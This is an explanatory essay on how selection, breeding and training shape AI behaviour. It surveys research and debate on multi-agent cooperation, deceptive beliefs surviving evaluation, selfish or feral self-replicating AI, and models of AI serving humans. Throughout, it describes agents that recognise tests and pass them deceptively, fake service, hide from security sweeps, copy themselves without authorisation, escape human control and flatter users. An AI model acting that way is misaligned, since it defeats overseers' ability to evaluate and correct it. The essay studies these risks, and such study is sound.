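In another experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he measured the organism's copying rate in a separate test and deleted the organism if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. The organisms began to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck and copied faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying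 rates in the normal environment.

Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such failures occur. In most cases, the researchers noticed and fixed the problem. But Ofria's organisms were far too simple to understand that they were in a test, let alone to want to deceive anyone, so selection alone can produce agents that behave well only when someone is checking.

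### Shared resources

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a simple video game. Each agent could fire a beam that briefly removed its rival from the game. The agents fired more often when apples were scarce, and those with larger neural networks were more aggressive. In another game, which rewarded two wolves more for catching their prey together, agents with larger networks cooperated more.

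Researchers now run similar experiments with language models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a game called GovSim, in which each agent decides every month how much to take from a shared resource, such as a fishery, and then discusses it with the others. The game lasts up to 12 months but ends early if the resource collapses. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the original GovSim study found that only a small fraction of models could sustain the resource, mostly because the others failed to predict the long-term effects of taking too much.

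Better reasoning should help with that problem. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also describes a related game in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish those who don't. Models built for reasoning avoided paying to punish others and took advantage of others' contributions more often, which left everyone with less.

A September 2026 version of GovSim lets five agents make and enforce their own rules, including fines and expulsion. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that self-government made it 22.5 percentage points more likely that all five survived when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to feed everyone.

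In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added selection to a similar game. They asked three language models to write strategies that were either selfish or good for the group. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and one of these two kinds of strategy. After every round of games, users tended to copy others who had earned more. The researchers ran this experiment 100 times, for 2,000 generations each time.

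In groups of 4 that shared a renewable resource, 56% of users ended up with the group-minded attitude, and welfare was 91% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, only 19% were group-minded and welfare was 15%. The likely reason is group selection, which also works best in animals when groups are small. A fleet of AI assistants that shared a network with millions of others would be more like the large groups.

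### Norms passed down generations of language models

Language models can also pass on strategies in words. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could gain only through its reputation. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, and a little about how its earlier partners had behaved. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and did five runs with each model.

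Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, those based on GPT-4o became less generous, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. Agents in those two runs began by giving away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three, so a small difference at the start may have had a large effect. When agents could pay to punish others, the Claude groups did even better, but the Gemini groups punished so often that they became poorer.

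It is hard to know how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, so the model may simply have tended to make strategies kinder when it rewrote them, a possibility Vallinder and Hughes did not rule out.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) compared evolution with and without selection. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different written instructions and had them do arithmetic for 25 rounds. They replaced agents that went bankrupt with new ones, whose instructions were altered copies of those of profitable agents. In one market, agents were fined for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, agents paid for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they produced, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. When the researchers removed agents at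 random instead, accuracy drifted up to 67%, though with only ten runs this could have been chance.

Nobody told the agents about the payments, so they could not have been scheming. The second market rewarded brevity, not wrong answers, but agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Similarly, selecting agents for speed or low cost could make them less careful about people if care took time.

Newer language models still tend to favour cooperation in simple games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment with four newer models, which wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each population of 12 agents then evolved until all its agents had the same attitude. When the three attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of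 12 combinations of model and instructions.

But the cooperative advantage was fragile. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start and 10% of moves went wrong, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs. We would expect about 67% if selection had no effect, so these errors largely cancelled the advantage of cooperating. Asking all four models to criticise and improve their strategies also raised the payoffs of each model's aggressive strategies relative to its cooperative ones.

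How much a model cooperates also depends heavily on who trained it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The models competed in similar ways, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Over successive generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If models became more cooperative as they became more competent, both rates should have risen.

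### A simulation of evolving values

Developers test AI models for good behaviour and build on the ones that do well, which is a kind of selection. Eicher (2026) simulates this selection over many generations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each "model" in the simulation is a set of beliefs, not a language model. Each belief has two numbers, a true value that measures how good or bad its effects are and an alignment signal that measures how good it looks on a test. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but has bad effects.

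A model's test score is the average signal of the beliefs that the questions bring out. Suppose model A has two beliefs, with signals of 0.6 and 0.4 and true values of 0.5 and 0.3. Its score is 0.5 and its total true value is 0.8. Model B's two beliefs have signals of 0.9 and 0.5 but true values of −0.6 and 0.2, so it scores 0.7 although its total true value is −0.4. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to *e*^(β × score), where β is the strength of selection. With β = 1, B is about 1.2 times as likely as A to become a parent. With β = 15, it is about 20 times as likely.

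The most important quantity is ρ, the correlation between signal and true value. In the simplest version, the proportion of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25% when ρ = 0, about 10% when ρ = 0.8 and zero when ρ = 1. Selection removes beliefs that look bad, whatever their true value, so deceptive ones can become a larger share of those that remain. With ρ = 0, their share rose to about 35%. Average test scores were nearly the same at every value of ρ, so an evaluator could not have learned from the scores whether the models were any good.

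Eicher then drew beliefs from a good group, a roughly neutral group and a deceptive group. When only 10% came from the deceptive group, about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. Some of these may have been neutral beliefs with slightly negative values, but the models were still much worse than their test scores suggested. Allowing beliefs to mutate raised test scores by 38% under strong selection. True value did not improve, and was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

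Eicher also tried several remedies. One was to keep adding test questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that had become common, but on its own this lowered true value by 0.060. Another was to raise ρ over time, so that evaluators got better at telling good beliefs from bad ones. This reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell, and the gain in true value was not statistically significant.

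Combining both remedies with mutation worked best. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 percentage points and true value rose by 0.122. Test scores changed by −0.006, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.554), although the paper's conclusion reports a significant improvement. Even this combination did not eliminate deceptive beliefs. The simulation didn't test the measures in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary. It also assumes that evaluators will improve, which is the hard part when judging a real AI system.

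### Keeping the agents that behave well

One way to seek safe AI through evolution would be to evolve agents in a simulated world, watch how they treat one another, and release only the kind ones. Chalmers suggested in 2010 that developers should first create advanced AI in a sealed virtual world and study it there. In a 2019 paper, Jeff Clune, one of the organisers of the Lehman collection, proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would produce general AI with much less design by hand. They would search for better neural networks, better ways for them to learn, and new environments to train them in. Clune did not claim that agents made this way would be safe.

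Watching the agents would certainly help us remove openly violent ones. How far we could trust the rest would depend on how common human-compatible values were to begin with. Suppose we evolve 10,000 agents, and our test passes every agent with such values (the good agents) and 5% of the others. If 20% of the 10,000 are good, 2,000 good agents and 400 others pass, so 83% of those we keep are good. If only 1% are good, 100 good agents and 495 others pass, so only 17% of those we keep are good. Repeating the test won't help if the same agents pass every time.

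An agent can also pass because its neighbours can retaliate, or because it cares only about agents like itself. A much better test would be to put weak, useless simulated humans in the world and see whether the agents still treated them well. But the agents might learn to protect whatever the simulation counted as a human, which might not include us. A highly intelligent agent might also realise that it was in a simulation and behave well until its release. Developers could hide the signs of a simulation, but even Ofria's organisms evolved a way to pass his test after he disguised it. Developers also could not safely give an agent a real chance to overpower humanity to see whether it would.

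In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman examined a related difficulty with searches that, like natural evolution, have no fixed goal and keep producing new kinds of things. Such searches are useful because they find what nobody expected, but this also makes their products hard to predict and control. Developers could restrict a search to agents they already understand, but it would then be less likely to invent anything new, and perhaps less likely to reach human-level rationality at all. An unrestricted search may produce agents whose behaviour the developers' tests were never designed to measure.

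## Selection among AI systems: breeding compared with uncontrolled reproduction

Selection also acts on AI systems outside these experiments. Companies copy the models that customers like, retire the rest, and build each new version from the last one. This shapes later systems even if nobody thinks of it as evolution.

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use them to ask what will happen to AI. In slightly simpler words, they are:

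1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring tend to inherit the traits that made their parents more or less successful.

The three conditions for selection don't require genes or living cells, and AI systems seem to meet them all. Models differ in their abilities and habits, people copy some far more than others, and a new model usually inherits much of its design from an older one. A *lineage* is a family of AI systems that share inherited weights, code or a training recipe, and it can grow or die out much as a family of animals can.

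Lewontin's conditions apply whether or not people do the selecting, so they cover both farmed sheep and wild wolves. *Breeding* is selection in which people set the criteria and control reproduction. In *wild selection*, variants reproduce without human control, and nobody chooses which ones spread. Most of the debate about evolving AI is about whether it is more like breeding or wild selection.

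### Why competition might favour selfish AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection would turn AI against human interests. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. The exceptions, such as helping relatives and returning favours, would not protect humans from AI that far surpassed them.
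3. Competition between companies and between countries will stop people from selecting for safer traits.

Conclusion: the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others, whatever the agent's motives. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent never to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. If the lawbreaking makes money, other companies will copy the rival's agent.

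Hendrycks also expects people to give up control gradually. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that checks one in a hundred, and may go out of business. Careful developers can't prevent this on their own, because less careful ones will still build selfish agents. He considers this outcome likely, though not certain, and it is close to the opposite of the hope that evolution would make agents harmless.

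### What breeders can select for

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion because evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, and the changes between generations are small and unplanned. AI differs in both respects. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so AI systems inherit traits from several lineages, and engineers make large changes on purpose.

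For them, the most important difference is that people choose which AI systems to keep. Biologists usually count animals as domesticated if humans control their reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI is thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. For example, people built GPT-5, whereas natural selection would have required GPT-4 to compete in the wild and make slightly altered copies of itself.

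Breeders have produced many gentle dogs, even though natural selection may tend to produce selfish animals. People kill dogs that attack them, or at least stop them from breeding, so aggression towards people lowers a dog's fitness. Lewontin's conditions hold for these dogs as fully as for wolves. Hendrycks notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction is crucial for predicting selfishness.

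They add that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently while fully controlling their reproduction. How such agents treated people would depend on what their breeders wanted, and they could be highly rational whether they were bred to be harmless or dangerous.

Hendrycks could answer that companies under pressure will not select for what they really want. Boudry and Friederich reply that other dangerous technologies have become safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Pan Am's security failures helped bankrupt it after a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988. Nuclear power also became safer as it developed.

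Boudry and Friederich see two reasons why AI might be harder to manage. A nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, whereas a general AI system could cause harm in far more. Engineers also don't know in detail how large AI models work. Boudry and Friederich compare them to early plant breeders, who knew nothing of DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. In their view, though, even people who select without full understanding are selecting for something they want, and this need not favour selfishness.

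A clever AI system might work out what its breeders were looking for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that the system would have to be selfish already, so such deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it does little to show that bred systems would be safe, because a system might acquire a selfish goal by some accident of training, and selection by outward behaviour could then fail to remove it.

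Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about AI systems under human control, but they agree that systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money could gravely endanger human societies. Such systems would resemble domesticated animals that escape, breed freely and become *feral*. After many generations, the systems might seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them. The winners reproduce, and the robots become smarter and deadlier.

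They doubt that superintelligent AI would leave its own evolution to chance in this way. It might design its successors, as engineers design aircraft. But it would presumably choose successors that served its own goals, so people would be safer only if those goals already favoured them.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warn in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, which correspond closely to breeding, from "ecosystem" scenarios, which correspond closely to wild selection.

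Tierra is an old example of an ecosystem. It is a closed computer world in which programs copy themselves and nobody scores them. Over many generations, the programs evolved parasites, and then parasites of those parasites. Müller and his co-authors think that newer methods are becoming more like Tierra. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite software agents and keeps the new versions that look useful. The agents also get better at rewriting agents.

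Their main objection to the comparison with domestic animals is that farmers selected for traits such as milk or coat colour, which don't affect whether a cow can escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that has let people control other species. Animals became easier to control over thousands of years of breeding, but AI may become harder to control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

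According to the summary, an organism need not be intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. Likewise, AI that reproduced efficiently could take resources people need, long before it could reason as well as they do.

Imperfect control could make the problem worse, because it selects for programs that can evade it. Suppose one self-copying program in a thousand is unusually good at hiding. A security sweep removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only 90% of the good hiders, so the good hiders become ten times as common relative to the rest. After two more such sweeps, if the survivors multiply at equal rates in between, about half of the programs will be good at hiding. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in much the same way. Müller and his co-authors therefore want people to keep absolute and centralised control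 over AI reproduction.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his later PNAS commentary, Boudry agrees that uncontrolled selection would be dangerous but denies that it is close. He counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding because people still choose the coding tests its agents must pass to reproduce. He also points out that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control.

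The chess example shows that skill can exist without a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that can write software and use the internet has many more ways to escape, and in 2026 some AI agents broke into outside systems while carrying out tests.

Müller and his co-authors also objected that no single breeder controls AI. Anyone can download and modify a model with published weights. Its developer may have selected it for docility, but other people may select for the ability to hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that crops and dogs never had a single breeder either. Thousands of people bred them for different purposes, which made it less likely that they would all develop the same dangerous trait. He says AI that people select to be addictive is like cigarettes, whose harm comes from tobacco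 companies' aims and not from blind evolution.

The distinction between breeding and uncontrolled reproduction helps to explain where the harm comes from, but things that people design, such as cigarettes, can still be deadly. Breeding can therefore produce harmful agents even while humans remain in control.

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably become feral one day, through an accident or malice. He expects an arms race, like the one between computer viruses and the programs that detect them, in which neither side wins permanently. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and domesticated AI could help people hunt feral AI. He admits that humans wiped out several species of large mammals, but says those animals had no intelligent allies.

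Humanity might well survive an arms race of this kind, but survival is a much lower standard than harmlessness. Smallpox never came close to wiping out humanity, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people.

### Judging agents by their behaviour

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

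Suppose an agent behaves dangerously in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random situations would reveal nothing wrong about 90% of the time. If people then used the agent in a million situations, they could expect about 100 dangerous failures. An agent that could recognise the test would be even more likely to pass it.

Müller and colleagues also warn that AI that deceives people gains leverage over them, which it could use to become able to reproduce. They note that some AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. This ability did not evolve, but it could allow wild selection to begin.

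Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that breeders will probably be able to judge AI systems only by their outward behaviour. But he says all breeding was like this until recently, and people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is reassuring as long as mistakes are small and breeders can correct them, as when a misjudged dog bites its breeder. A misjudged AI system might make a million copies of itself before anyone notices.

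He is more sceptical about deception. He argues that a deceiver in biology gains something that helps it or its genes to survive, whereas a language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools a user. It may produce deceptive text because it learned from human writing, just as it may declare its love in a romantic story. He thinks people mistake such behaviour for a sign of evolved drives, when today's systems have only the narrow goals programmers gave them.

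This fits poorly with Boudry's earlier essay, which says that AI companies select against deception by retraining models that behave deceptively. If they do, selection could favour deception that is hard to detect, even in a model with no wish to survive, just as it favoured the digital organisms that passed Ofria's test. The strength of this effect depends on how often companies miss the deception.

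The two sides hold similar positions on policy. Boudry distrusts the precautionary principle, which he blames for needless opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

Regulators would need to know when breeding was turning into uncontrolled reproduction. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter by Rana and Singh (2026), proposes checks that would apply to AI systems of any intelligence. The checks cover whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its instructions, memory or code persist from one instance to the next, what produces those changes, and what determines which versions survive. They also cover the system's access to the internet and other outside resources. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each lineage and to prevent agents from acquiring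 computing power or releasing themselves without supervision.

### Butler's hope as a mathematical model

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined a future in which machines ruled the world. He thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", since they would depend on us as we depend on the lower animals. But people depend on chickens and often treat them badly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) models Butler's idea mathematically to find when selection would favour AI that serves people.

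The individuals in their model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. In each cycle of training and release, which might last from three months to a year, an instance either serves people, which leaves it fewer resources for copying, or spends all its resources on making more copies. Members of a lineage inherit the same chance of choosing service.

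Most cycles are normal, but occasionally a shock hits the whole lineage, such as a power failure or a fault in software that all the instances share. The instances then need repairs before they can reproduce. The lineage may be able to repair some of the damage itself, and people repair some of it. If people prefer to repair instances that have served them, service works like insurance. It uses a few resources in normal cycles but makes repair more likely after a shock.

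Dependence on people is not enough to produce this effect. If people repair instances regardless of how they behaved, an instance that never serves anyone gets the same repairs without spending resources on service. Serving people may make them richer and better at repairs, but rival lineages share that benefit.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, uses a simpler example to show why a lineage may do best with a mixture of behaviours. Suppose that in 80% of generations only agents that pursue a task leave copies, and in the other 20% only agents that follow a rule do. Any single agent has the best chance of leaving copies if it always pursues the task, but a lineage made up only of such agents dies out the first time copying depends on following the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 80% of members pursue the task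 and 20% follow the rule.

In Lo and Zhao's model, when people give no rewards in normal times, selection favours a lineage in which the share of instances that serve people is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/*r*.

The share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives a number above 1. The symbols have the following meanings.

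- *p* is the probability of a shock in any one cycle.
- *c* is the fraction of an instance's normal resources that it spends on serving people.
- *s* is how accurately people target their repairs. They repair an instance that served them with probability *s* and one that did not with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* = 2*s* − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 1 when people never make a mistake and 0 when they choose at random, in which case the favoured share is 0.
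- *h*<sub>A</sub> is the lineage's capacity to repair itself, measured as the number of copies each instance leaves after a shock without human help.
- *h*<sub>H</sub> is human repair capacity, measured as the number of extra copies an instance leaves if people repair it.

The fraction *p*/*c* is the value of service as insurance, which is higher when shocks are common and service takes few resources. The formula then subtracts one amount for repairs that humans mistakenly give to instances that served nobody, and another for self-repair, which makes human help less valuable.

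To see where *p*/*c* comes from, suppose that people target perfectly and the lineage can't repair itself. Each normal cycle multiplies the lineage by an amount proportional to 1 − *fc*, because a share *f* of its members pay the cost *c*. A shock multiplies it by an amount proportional to *f*, because only those members get repaired. Its long-run growth therefore depends on

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *fc*),

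which is greatest when *f* = *p*/*c*.

If *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, a shock comes about once in 50 cycles and service uses a tenth of an instance's resources. The favoured share is then 0.02/0.1 = 20%. Over 50 cycles with one shock, a lineage with this share ends up about 13 times as large as one whose members always serve people. A lineage whose members never serve anyone grows fastest until the shock, which wipes it out.

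If people target their repairs with 90% accuracy, *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8. The share falls to 0.2 − (0.98 × 0.1)/0.8 = 0.0775, or about 8%. Self-repair reduces it further, as the table shows.

| Targeting accuracy (*s*) | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5% of human capacity | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
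| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With perfect targeting, the share would reach zero once a lineage's capacity for self-repair is about 20% of human capacity. At 90% accuracy, it reaches zero at about 6%, so selection would not favour service in a lineage with a tenth of human capacity. Below about 86% accuracy, selection favours no service, even in a lineage that depends on people for every repair.

Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. Selection favours service by every instance whenever *r* × *B* is at least *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal resources. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 0.1, a reward of 12.5% is enough. In this model, people can get AI that always serves them, but only if they keep rewarding it and keep checking which instances they reward.

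### Why rationality is missing from the formula

None of the symbols represents how well an AI instance reasons. Each instance inherits a probability of serving people, and selection favours the probability that leaves the most copies in the long run. No instance has to foresee a shock or understand why serving people helps its lineage. Two lineages that gave up the same amount to serve people, and had the same shocks and repairs, would face the same selection pressure even if one consisted of simple programs and the other of excellent planners.

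Better reasoning could still change the favoured share. A more capable lineage might find more efficient ways to serve people, which would lower *c* and raise the share. It might also learn to repair itself, which would raise *h*<sub>A</sub>, or to look helpful when it wasn't, which would lower *s*, and either change would reduce the share. Nothing in the model implies that the first effect would outweigh the other two, so the model doesn't support the idea that agents become safer as they become more rational.

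Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions and not forecasts. The formula depends on several assumptions.

- Each cycle is either normal or a shock for every instance at once, and one cycle doesn't affect the chance of a shock in the next.
- Instances in a lineage make their choices independently. If they all made the same choice in each cycle, a mixture would no longer protect the lineage.
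- The lineage is large enough for the shares to be exact, and its members inherit their behaviour faithfully.
- People are equally accurate about instances that served them and those that did not.
- The costs and repair capacities stay the same long enough for selection to do its work, and the best behaviour already exists somewhere in the population.
- Instances do not predict selection and plan around it, or influence the people who judge them.

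The assumption about planning is the hardest to accept for agents with human-level rationality. Such agents might serve people while depending on them for repairs, and secretly develop the ability to do the repairs themselves.

"Service" in the model also differs from harmlessness. An instance that copies itself and ignores people might do no damage, and one that serves some people might injure others. The formula shows when selection favors useful work for humans, so it is only indirect evidence about whether agents would harm people.

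### Whether dependence would last

Selection itself can weaken the conditions that favour service. Lo and Zhao let lineages invest in their own repair capacity. With a cost of 0.1 and 90% targeting accuracy, each unit of resources that a lineage puts into service brings it extra repairs worth 8 times *h*<sub>H</sub>. If the same unit would yield more than that through self-repair, selection favours switching entirely to self-repair, and service drops abruptly to zero.

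Growth in the number of instances can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, and self-repair starts at 1% of human capacity per instance. If the number of instances grows sevenfold, each gets a seventh as much human help, so self-repair rises to 7% of human capacity per instance. At 90% accuracy, that is enough to end service, and service never returns if the lineage can keep growing without people.

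People may also stop checking which AI systems have behaved well, because checking takes effort and they benefit even if somebody else does it. If those who check gain nothing extra, in the model they leave fewer descendants than those who don't, and careful targeting disappears. This part of the model treats checking as an inherited trait, which is doubtful. Governments could pay inspectors, for example. But Lo and Zhao are right that somebody has to do the work or pay for it.

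Even if some AI instances always served people, there might be too few of them to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that service helps the human population grow, that self-directed AI activity reduces it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more common. If the two effects are equally strong and eventually outweigh every other influence on human numbers, people need at least half of all instances to serve them. With the earlier figures, selection would favour a share of at most 20%, so the human population would shrink towards zero if AI could keep growing without human help.

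In this model, AI that can't repair itself at all can't drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, people make fewer repairs, shocks destroy more of the AI, and the population recovers. Butler was therefore partly right, since complete dependence protects people from extinction even if AI has no tendency to be kind. But their numbers may still fall repeatedly, and the protection can fail once AI can recover and grow by itself.

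When AI can repair itself and human repair capacity grows with the population, luck may decide the outcome. Early shocks slow the AI down and give people time to become numerous enough that serving them is worthwhile for the AI. In 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, people reached that number within ten human generations 52% of the time.

### What happens under human control, and after it

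Besides choosing what to repair, breeders can stop AI systems from reproducing. Lo and Zhao examine how well this works when breeders make mistakes. In one example, service reduces an instance's growth by 10%, faking service reduces it by 15%, and escaping from human control reduces it by 20%. People misjudge 10% of the instances that neither fake nor escape, and they cut the growth of any instance they judge to be self-directed.

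If the penalty is a 10% cut, instances that openly ignore people grow fastest. Genuine service does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. At 90%, faking does best, because honest instances sometimes receive the penalty by mistake and fakers never do. Breeders who responded to every failure with a harsher penalty could therefore end up with more deception.

Breeders would also have to stay in control of AI. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits bred into their ancestors, and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. AI that escaped from its breeders might likewise stay docile for a time, but its generations would be much shorter than a dog's, so it could lose that docility sooner. Lo and Zhao calculate what would happen if serving people reduced an AI instance's reproduction by 5% per cycle and people gave it no special treatment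 in return. After 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation, the ratio of instances that always serve people to those that never do would fall to about 8% of its starting value.

The change can also be slow enough to mislead people. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations in which human control had favoured service and then ended. People still directed most of their repairs to instances that served them. After one human generation, the average share of service was still at least 87% in all three populations. It typically took another 11 to 44 human generations to come close to its final level. In one population, that level was 20%, which was below the minimum of one third that people needed to survive.

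## What training has produced in current AI models

People select among lineages of AI models when they choose which to keep and copy, but each model's behaviour comes mainly from its training, which selects differently from both breeding and natural evolution. Trained models are the closest existing thing to the agents in the harmlessness claim. They already do much of the work that skilled people do, and researchers can change their training and observe how their behaviour changes.

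### Training as selection

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts from random values, which produce gibberish. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and records the error as a single number, the loss. It calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. Engineers call this gradient descent and repeat it over trillions of tokens.

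Suppose a model had only one parameter, *w*, and its loss were (*w* − 3)<sup>2</sup>. At *w* = 1, the loss is 4 and the slope of the loss is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so raising *w* lowers the loss. Raising *w* by one tenth of the slope's size takes it to 1.4 and the loss to 2.56. The next step takes *w* to 1.72 and the loss to about 1.64, and the steps get smaller as *w* approaches 3.

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually train the model further. They may *fine-tune* it on examples of the answers they want, or use reinforcement learning.

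Gradient descent, like natural selection, favours changes that improve a score, whatever the reason for the improvement. If a model that wanted to help people and one that wanted their thanks gave identical answers throughout training, they would have the same loss.

Natural selection finds improvements through random mutations and the number of descendants each whole organism leaves, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful direction for every parameter at every step. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that evolution had to fit its instructions for a brain into about 750 megabytes of DNA. They suspect that this limit helped to make people kind, because the simplest way for so few genes to produce someone who looked like a good friend was to produce someone who was one. A model with billions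 of parameters has room for a vast number of separate conversational habits, so it could learn to sound friendly without being a good friend. This is a conjecture, and they accept that gradient descent also favours simple solutions to some degree.

### The argument from human evolution

People evolved under selection for fitness but ended up wanting sweetness, sex and affection instead. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts something similar for AI. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to hoard, and probably don't know that winter is coming. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that people have silenced. Evolution could find urges like these much more easily than a plan for leaving descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares think training finds such urges too, and suggest that chatbots learned to flatter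 users because flattery earned approval, even from users at risk of psychosis.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution is the wrong thing to compare with gradient descent. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up the brain's learning rules and built-in rewards, and the brain then learns on its own. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Death then erases everything the brain learned, apart from what culture passes on, and evolution makes one small adjustment to the genes. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the model's learned behaviour directly.

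On this view, modern people are a new set of learners with much the same genes as ancestral people, not ancestral people who finished their training and then met a new environment. They grow up in a world that contains ice cream, and eating it triggers the brain's reward for sugar and fat, so they learn to want more. This shows only that learners come to do what brings them reward, and a developer can respond by not rewarding an AI for bad behaviour. Pope expects a model trained to act in a certain way to act similarly in similar situations.

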